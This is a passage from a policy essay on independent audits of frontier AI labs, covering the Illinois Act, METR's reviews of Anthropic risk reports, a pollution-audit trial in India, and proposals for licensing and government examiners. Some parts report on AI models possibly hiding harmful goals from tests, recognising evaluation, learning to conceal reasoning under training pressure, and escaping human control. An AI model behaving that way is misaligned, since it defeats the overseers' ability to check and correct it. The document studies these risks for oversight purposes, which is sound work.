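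This access creates risks for the lab. To reduce them, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored company devices or work on the lab's premises, and run their tests in a secure environment. The lab shouldn't be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare its next model for them. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

The Illinois Act provides some of this by giving the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the lab publishes under the Act. The lab may require the auditor to read the material on the lab's premises, and may restrict copying and note taking, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

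On-site reading is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose. Limits on notes are more troubling, because an auditor without notes or copies will find it hard to show later how the evidence led to the conclusion, and others can't easily check the work. The Act implies that auditors will have some working papers, since any that reach the state are exempt from freedom of information requests, but it doesn't guarantee that auditors can keep them.

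The word "materials" is also open to dispute. It plainly covers documents, but it is less clear whether it covers interviews with engineers or the use of a model without safeguards. A lab could argue that an auditor can judge compliance without either. The Act requires a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, and the auditor could answer that nobody can write one without talking to the people who run those controls. The access clause doesn't specify who would settle the dispute, whereas Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator.

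The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is more explicit about testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. This testing doesn't amount to an audit of the company.

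### METR's reviews

The closest real cases come from METR, an evaluation nonprofit in California. It doesn't accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though labs have given it access and free use of their models.

METR's first review of this kind ran from 20 August to 28 October 2025. Anthropic had written a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, were very unlikely to sabotage the company's work or act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It also interviewed one employee who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check that the accounts matched.

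One of METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct a claim. The company had first told METR that it put negligible training pressure on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model penalised in training for what it writes there could learn to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant disagreements with the reasoning. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, although three METR employees are among their co-authors.

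METR looked at Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way in March 2026 and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't have hidden harmful goals from the company's tests, partly because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

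METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, finished in late April 2026, makes the best case for checking claims as well as compliance. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five people initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thought that such follow-ups could make people play down the risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

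Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants in its survey believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026), in the review it published in May, explained that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic ran the survey and published the result, but might have missed these problems.

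### From reviews of reports to reviews of companies

In these reviews, METR mostly assessed an argument that Anthropic had written. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced plans to assess each company as a whole, and it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early example of an outside assessment of internal AI use at several labs, though it covers only the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape human control.

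METR had the deepest access in a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, but the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the data was analysed. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The study was close to AAL-2 in length and access to staff, but it addressed a single question.

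METR could also compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a higher true figure plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement wasn't necessarily false, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and only someone who had read both could notice. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

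Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

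Some of METR's other work is much lighter, though a press release could describe it in similar terms. Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days, received benchmark scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic, and interviewed one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR (2026) signed off on the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it didn't do so or redact anything. An auditor under the Illinois Act could hardly accept a veto, since the lab must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

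Brundage now leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 that promotes outside audits of frontier labs (Fortune, 2026). He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute wasn't trying to become an auditor itself, so it may not be the organisation to try out AAL-2, though it did plan some pilot audits. It doesn't appear to have published a completed one yet.

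### Whether the science is good enough

An auditor can't verify a claim that nobody knows how to test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

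In both of its reviews of Opus 4.6, METR was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already used the model for weeks or months without a disaster. That is reasonable evidence about a model on general release, but an auditor won't have it before a launch, or for a model that never leaves the company. Internal models are one of the main reasons for auditing the whole company, yet the auditor would have the least evidence about them. By the time METR published its May review, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

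When the science is weak, an auditor can more easily find that a claim is unsupported than that it is true. METR needed no advanced method to see that a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" can't establish that a risk is very low. An auditor who didn't know whether a model was dangerous could often still report that the lab hadn't proved its claim, which would help a board decide whether to launch. But if auditors had to report this about every frontier model, customers couldn't use the results to compare labs, and the labs could fairly ask what evidence would be enough.

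Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards, and that those for frontier AI are still at an early stage. Until those standards mature, an auditor who judges a lab against "best practice" will sometimes have to decide what best practice is, and two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same lab. The auditor should therefore record separately whether the lab followed its protocol and whether its evidence supports its claim, so that a dispute over the second verdict would not affect the first.

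## The case for public examiners, and whether an auditor paid by the lab can be independent

Under the Illinois Act, a lab chooses its own auditor, pays the bill and can hire a different firm the following year. An auditor who reports a serious failure therefore risks losing the client. Accountants have long had the same problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt the next year after hiding large debts from investors, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

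Frontier labs could have even more power over their auditors because there are so few labs. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number at roughly five. An accounting firm with 200 clients can risk losing one, but a specialist firm that audited all five labs would lose about a fifth of its business if one left. Ashortage of auditors might also protect them, since a lab that dismissed one of three competent firms would have only two left to try. Nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger.

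A lab can put pressure on an auditor without paying it. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR needs the lab to grant it access, and an evaluator that embarrassed a lab could lose that access and be unable to do much of its research.

People who worry that an auditor paid by the lab may not be independent disagree about the remedy. Some would keep private auditors but write stricter rules for them or require them to be licensed. Others would no longer let the lab choose its auditor and would give the job to an industry body or government examiners.

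### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditing in India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had required its more polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year since the 1990s. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured the pollutants in its air and waste water and reported the results to the state regulator. The four economists worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants. They chose 233 at random to follow new audit rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed four things:

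- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no say.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the re-check.

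Under the old rules, the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates in the air broke the limit, but the researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen them. This suggests that the main problem was the way plants hired auditors, and that replacing a few dishonest firms would not have solved it.

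Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the normal differences between plants. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment as policy.

### How far the comparison holds

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A government that assigned auditors at random but let labs pay them and skipped the re-checks would be trying something the economists didn't test.

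The re-checks worked because pollution is easy to measure twice. Compliance with some of a lab's protocols is also easy to re-check. A second team could compare test dates with launch dates, or send the same thousand dangerous questions to a filter and count how many it blocked. It would be much harder to re-check an auditor's opinion that a safety committee had weighed the evidence properly, because two honest auditors might disagree.

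Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors and companies to audit. With hundreds of plants and many audit firms, no plant can predict which auditor it will get. But if there are five labs and perhaps three or four capable firms, some of which have conflicts of interest, only one firm might be eligible to audit a given lab. A public body could still appoint the auditor directly, which would remove the lab's choice without random assignment. Under either method, frequent changes would expose the lab's secrets to more auditors, and each new one would need months to understand its systems.

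Gujarat's audit market was also working very badly before the trial, so it had a lot of room to improve. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, and METR has openly disagreed with Anthropic. But a firm that earns large fees from compulsory audits will face different temptations than today's evaluators do, and no such firm has a record to judge yet.

Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could punish plants severely, even by closing them, so an honest report was a threat. A lab might care less about an honest report if it had few consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), warned that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other measures, such as a duty to fix the faults they find.

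### What the Illinois Act requires, and what it leaves open

The Illinois General Assembly included two rules on independence in Section 10. A lab may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The lab may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

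These rules would bar an audit firm from owning shares in the lab and bar the lab from offering a bonus for a clean report. But the lab could still drop an auditor who wrote a critical report, because refusing to renew a contract isn't a payment. Plants in Gujarat did not need to offer a bonus to get the readings they wanted.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether the term covers several common arrangements. An audit firm might earn more from advising a lab on its safeguards than from auditing them. A lab might give an evaluator free use of its models. A charity that carries out audits might depend on a donor who owns shares in the lab. The lead auditor might be hoping for a job at the lab. A broad reading would probably forbid some of these, but a lab's lawyers could argue that the term covers only ownership and loans.

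Section 10 also doesn't limit how many years an auditor may serve or require the lab to explain why it changed auditors. It lets the lab choose its auditor without specifying who at the lab should decide, so the executives whose decisions are under review could pick the reviewer.

American law settles most of these questions for financial audits of listed companies. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, an auditor may not keep a client's books or design its financial systems. The partner in charge must be replaced after five years, and the company's independent directors hire the auditor. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. The Illinois Act does require audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", and a court might decide that this includes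 accountants' own rules on independence, though a testing firm with no accountants on its staff could fairly argue that those rules don't apply.

Disclosure partly fills the gap, since the auditor's report must describe how the firm manages conflicts of interest and list any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit. This wording covers individuals more clearly than firms, so a reader might learn that one team member used to work at the lab but not that the firm had a large consulting contract with it. An auditor who wanted readers to trust the report could publish all the fees it received from the lab that year.

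A lab could also go further than the Act requires by letting independent directors choose the auditor, signing a three-year contract that it couldn't end early because of a bad finding, and changing firms when the contract expires. This would remove the yearly threat of dismissal, though the auditor might still want other work from the lab later.

The White House accord is vaguer still. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but the complaint is correct. The accord does not rule out one of Desai's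 examples, an evaluator that helped design the controls it later tests.

The accord's timetable makes matters slightly worse. The independent board committee is the natural body to choose an auditor, but the companies must hire one a month before the committee is due to meet. Unless a company already has such a committee, its managers will probably choose the auditor.

### Licensing private auditors

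If a regulator can withdraw an auditor's licence after a careless or dishonest audit, the auditor has a reason to resist pressure from the lab, even at the risk of losing it as a client.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes moves in California and Virginia towards state oversight of private AI auditors. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check AI companies. Its AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study a licensing scheme and recommend a bill, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. The Coalition is a campaign group that testified in favour of the California measures,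 so it is not a neutral source on how well they will work. California's register will list who the auditors are, but how much it shows about their competence and independence will depend on the standards behind it.

Two texts from the US House of Representatives, neither of which is law, go further. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They developed part of it into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act has two layers: an annual compliance audit for large developers, and a continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for very large ones.

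| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year |
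| What the outsider judges | Compliance with Section 10, including the lab's framework | Compliance with the lab's framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Both compliance and adequacy |
| How often | Every year | Every year | A report at least every six months | Every six months |
| Who chooses | The lab | The lab | The lab, from licensed verifiers | The lab, from licensed verifiers |
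| Who receives the report | The lab, which publishes a redacted copy | The lab, which publishes a redacted copy | The lab and the Commerce Department at the same time | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

The FRONTIER Act's independence rules for compliance audits are almost word for word the same as the Illinois rules, and they have the same gaps. The Act is clearer about access because it lists personnel and systems as well as records.

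The licensed assessment is stricter. To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and the Commerce Department would write rules on conflicts of interest and on reporting the verifier's sources of funding. The department could revoke the licence if the verifier's independence were later compromised. The verifier would have to send its report to the department and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't hide a bad one. The department could also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest provision in either text to Gujarat's re-checks. However, it wouldn't have to use a different verifier, and a firm may overlook faults in its own work.

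A change between the June draft and the July bill shows how easily a licensing rule can go wrong. Under the June draft, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The draft made no exception for a verifier that had warned about the problem, so reporting a failure could have given the regulator grounds to shut down the verifier. The July bill protects a verifier that identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the lab didn't make.

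Both texts would shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep financial auditors careful, and these bills would rely mostly on licensing to keep verifiers careful.

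Most importantly, both texts would let the lab choose and pay its verifier. A verifier would need the regulator's approval to keep operating, but it would depend on labs for work. The drafters seem to have seen this danger, because the July bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

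The model has influential supporters. Fathom, a nonprofit that takes no donations from companies, including frontier labs, developed the idea of independent verification and promotes it to lawmakers. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal requirement for outside assessments. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Without such records, an auditor can do little to check a decision made months earlier.

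Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as now one of three serious proposals in Congress, and the least prescriptive of them. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models, which might have prevented the Illinois audits.

### A standards body for the industry

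In a July 2026 essay recounted by Rubio-Licht, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead proposed a US-led standards body for testing frontier models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join and pay fees. FINRA writes rules, sends its own staff to examine members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work. A broker pays for its own examination but can't choose or replace the examiner. This combines central payment with outside assignment, two of the features the Gujarat trial tested. Such a body could also pay more than the government does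 and hire specialists faster.

It would still have to avoid serving its members. FINRA has thousands of them, so no single broker can easily dominate it. A body with five members, each paying a large share of the budget, would be much easier to influence, and all five would benefit from rules that none of them found too hard to meet. Even with its advantages, FINRA has a mixed record. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received several credible warnings about a multibillion-dollar fraud by the financier Allen Stanford and failed to investigate properly.

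A testing body would also do only part of an auditor's job, unless it examined the companies' conduct as well as their models.

Elon Musk suggested in September that labs should test each other's models before release, and wanted the leading Chinese companies to take part. Rival labs have the skills and wouldn't be anxious to please the lab they were testing. But they would have their own reasons to find fault, and few labs would want to show a competitor the internal records that an audit requires.

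### Government examiners inside the labs

Some critics reject any arrangement run by the industry. On 16 September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and other groups argued in a letter to the Senate about AI legislation, published by ARI (2026), that companies can't be trusted to set the rules for their own safety. They want binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. They don't specify who should employ the auditors.

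The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote it with Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues explain that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could check whether a lab was keeping its safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed legislation that would combine evaluators inside labs with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Anthropic has already given a METR team this kind of access voluntarily, but it could withdraw that access unless a law prevented it from doing so.

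A lab can't choose or dismiss government examiners, and they don't depend on it for future business. An examiner who works in the building all year could also watch decisions as people make them, which would deal with Germer's complaint about late oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five labs to examine, the government might do the work faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

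Banking already has public examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps full-time examiners at the largest American banks and charges the banks for them. But its own review in 2017 found that it had missed chances to stop staff at Wells Fargo from opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Its examiners had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010, and the reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had investigated them properly. Examiners who spend years inside one company can start to see things as its managers do, even if the company has no say over their careers.

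The government would also struggle to recruit qualified examiners. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation pay technical experts up to the salary of the US vice-president, which is high for a civil servant but modest for a senior AI researcher. It would authorise $100 million a year for all the centre's work, including audits. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that government checks before a model's release will be effective only if the centre has enough staff and tools to keep up with every launch.

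Government examiners would be independent of the lab but not of politics. An administration that wanted a model released quickly, or disliked a company's executives, could pressure the examiners. A private auditor with a contract and a professional reputation might resist such pressure better than an official whose superiors can reassign them.

A mixed system looks more practical than any of these models alone. A public body could choose the private auditor from a licensed list, pay it from a levy on the labs and repeat a sample of its tests. This would keep most of what worked in Gujarat without requiring the government to hire every specialist. The levy would be small compared with the labs' revenue, and the public body would need only a few people who could recognise bad work. None of the current American bills described here includes all three measures for private auditors.

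### Why staff must be free to talk

Even an independent auditor has to learn much of what it needs to know from the lab's employees. Minutes may show that a safety committee approved a launch, but only someone who was there can tell the auditor that nobody had read the test results. Employees won't volunteer this if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on 9 October 2026 has made this worry more concrete. The company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak was told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated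 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A lab needs rules about what its staff may share, even with an evaluator it trusts, and the researchers may have broken them. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator. Some will surely be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator, and an auditor would have trouble noticing that their answers were less frank.

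The law may not protect employees who report violations to an auditor. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would forbid employers to punish people for reporting violations of federal AI law to a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to someone else "working for the employer" who has the authority to investigate misconduct, but it doesn't list auditors. A dismissed employee might argue that an auditor hired by the lab was working for it, but that would be awkward to prove if the auditor is supposed to be independent. The Illinois Act has its own provision for reports by "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition might not include an engineer who noticed a skipped test while working on something else.

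The lab and the auditor could settle much of this in their contract before the work starts. The lab would tell all its staff in writing that they may answer the auditor's questions fully, and that doing so through the agreed channels doesn't breach their duty of confidentiality. The lab could still act against someone who sent secrets by private email. If it later dismissed or disciplined anyone who had spoken to the auditor, it would have to inform the auditor and the independent directors and give its reasons. The auditor could then decide whether to include the case in the report.

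## The case against requiring annual audits now

Several trade associations think it is too early for the law to require any audits of AI companies. TechNet, a group of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement in Illinois, and the Consumer Technology Association and the Business Software Alliance have fought similar measures in California. Some professional AI auditors and testers agree with parts of their case. Critics have had some success, since three earlier attempts to require audits of frontier labs failed.

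### How three audit clauses fell

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor to check their compliance with the bill, and would have created a state board to set auditing standards. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That warning was about the bill's coverage rather than its audits, but the industry did object to the audits. In a letter to Newsom the following August, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) listed their feasibility, scope and privacy risks among the bill's problems.

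Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no audit clause until an Assembly committee added one on 16 July 2025. The official analysis for that day's hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), includes the text. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its own safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to judge. The committee approved the bill with no votes against, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

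The clause was gone by early September. The same committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 11 September, lists its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't specify which concern was decisive. Other changes on the list cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who would have included auditors. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that enforcement would now rest mostly on insiders.

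As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would also have required large developers to hire auditors and send annual reports to the state's Attorney General, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers removed the audit clause before passing the bill in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* mentions concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. Governor Hochul negotiated further cuts to the bill that December.

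Both sides in California cited the audits in New York's bill after New York had dropped them. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave them as a reason to add audits to SB 53, linking to an out-of-date version of New York's bill. In August, the Consumer Technology Association complained to Newsom about the same audits. The New York State Senate has published a later bill that would add a yearly check by an outside verifier, but it isn't law.

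No lab was ever audited under these clauses, so their defeat is evidence about politics and doesn't show whether audits would have worked.

### No agreed standard

TechNet's Ninia Linero told an Illinois committee in May 2026 that the state would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The Business Software Alliance (2026) made a related argument against SB 813, California's bill on registering private AI auditors. It argued that audit methods still vary with the system, the risk and the purpose of the check, so a state that approves auditors now may favour methods that turn out to be poor. The alliance doesn't speak for every member on every bill. Its members include OpenAI, which supported the Illinois Act, and EY, which could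 earn money from audits.

The critics are right about the facts. The labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing frontier models' dangerous abilities and that different assessors' results are therefore hard to compare. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) also describes how small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a test result.

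The lack of standards is a much bigger problem for judging whether a safeguard is "sufficient" than for checking whether a lab did what it promised. It is therefore a good reason to limit the first compulsory audits mostly to questions of fact, but a weaker reason to have no audits.

Financial audits also became mandatory before auditing standards were finished. In 1933, Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public, when American accountants had official guidance but no general auditing standards. Five years later, it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. Its auditor hadn't visited the warehouses to count the stock, because normal practice didn't require it. The accountants' professional body made such checks standard in 1939 and approved its first general standards in 1948.

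This history supports both sides. Standards did follow the mandate, but they developed quickly only after a huge fraud. Accountants in 1933 also had decades of practice, whereas auditors of frontier labs have only a handful of reviews to learn from.

### Too few qualified people

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who claims to have audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs experts to match every role in the development team. A team can't audit a role that none of its members understand. Very few organisations could meet that test for a frontier lab. The Frontier Model Forum likewise finds that few outside bodies can do rigorous and secure assessments. The shortage extends beyond frontier models. Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy*, counted only a handful of firms that audited automated decision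 tools, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire.

Supporters of a mandate reply that firms won't train auditors until somebody has to hire them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made this argument in July 2025 and chose 2030 as the starting date to give the market four years to grow. Illinois has allowed much less time. Even after its lawmakers moved the start from 2027 to 2028, there are just under 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit duty.

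However, few auditors are needed, because only about five labs are at the frontier. Chiodo's test is also stricter than a compliance audit requires. Someone who checks whether a lab followed its launch procedure must understand the procedure and the records, but doesn't need to be able to train the model. The audit team would need a biologist to judge whether the lab's biological tests were any good, and a mandate can't produce experienced biologists in 18 months.

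Some evidence on this will come soon, when the six companies in the White House accord choose their auditors. If several choose the same firm, or one that has never examined a frontier model, critics will have a strong example.

The Business Software Alliance worries that a government might hide the shortage of qualified auditors by approving weak firms. It objected that SB 813 didn't require auditors to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. These requirements are sensible, but no firm could show much experience of auditing frontier labs today, so a strict experience requirement would leave labs with nobody to hire. A regulator could instead accept less experience at first and check a sample of each firm's work.

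### Leaks

An auditor who sees how a lab's safeguards work could, carelessly or deliberately, help someone defeat them, and a leak of the model weights would be worse. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised a similar concern about SB 53, which requires labs to send the state short summaries of their internal risk assessments. In a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September 2025, they warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries, and that disclosure could "unintentionally make us less safe". An auditor would see far more, and much more sensitive, information than those summaries contain, and a firm that audited several labs would hold secrets from all of them, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

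Illinois has partly answered this objection by letting labs keep sensitive material on their own premises and restrict copying. According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers also amended the bill after Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others raised concerns. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, what the audit covers and how proprietary information is protected. California's legislators had faced similar complaints and removed the audit requirement.

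Auditors rarely need a copy of the weights, because they can test a model through the lab's own computers. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless as none. Interviews at the lab are also easier to keep secure than a large transfer of files.

The risk of leaks therefore justifies strict rules about copying and storage, but not letting the lab alone decide what the auditor may see. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That advice is reasonable as long as the lab and the assessor agree on what is necessary, but a lab that had skipped a test would have a reason to call the test log too sensitive to share.

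### Speed

A lab that releases a model every six weeks will launch eight or nine between one annual audit and the next. By the time the auditor reports, customers may have stopped using half of them. Newsom wrote in his veto message that any effective system of rules "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", and an annual audit doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum also says that an outside review describes a system at one moment and may miss later changes.

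An annual audit may not judge whether a particular model is safe until months after its release, which is a serious problem. If an auditor decides in December that the safeguards on a model released in March were too weak, the public has already been exposed to the risk for nine months.

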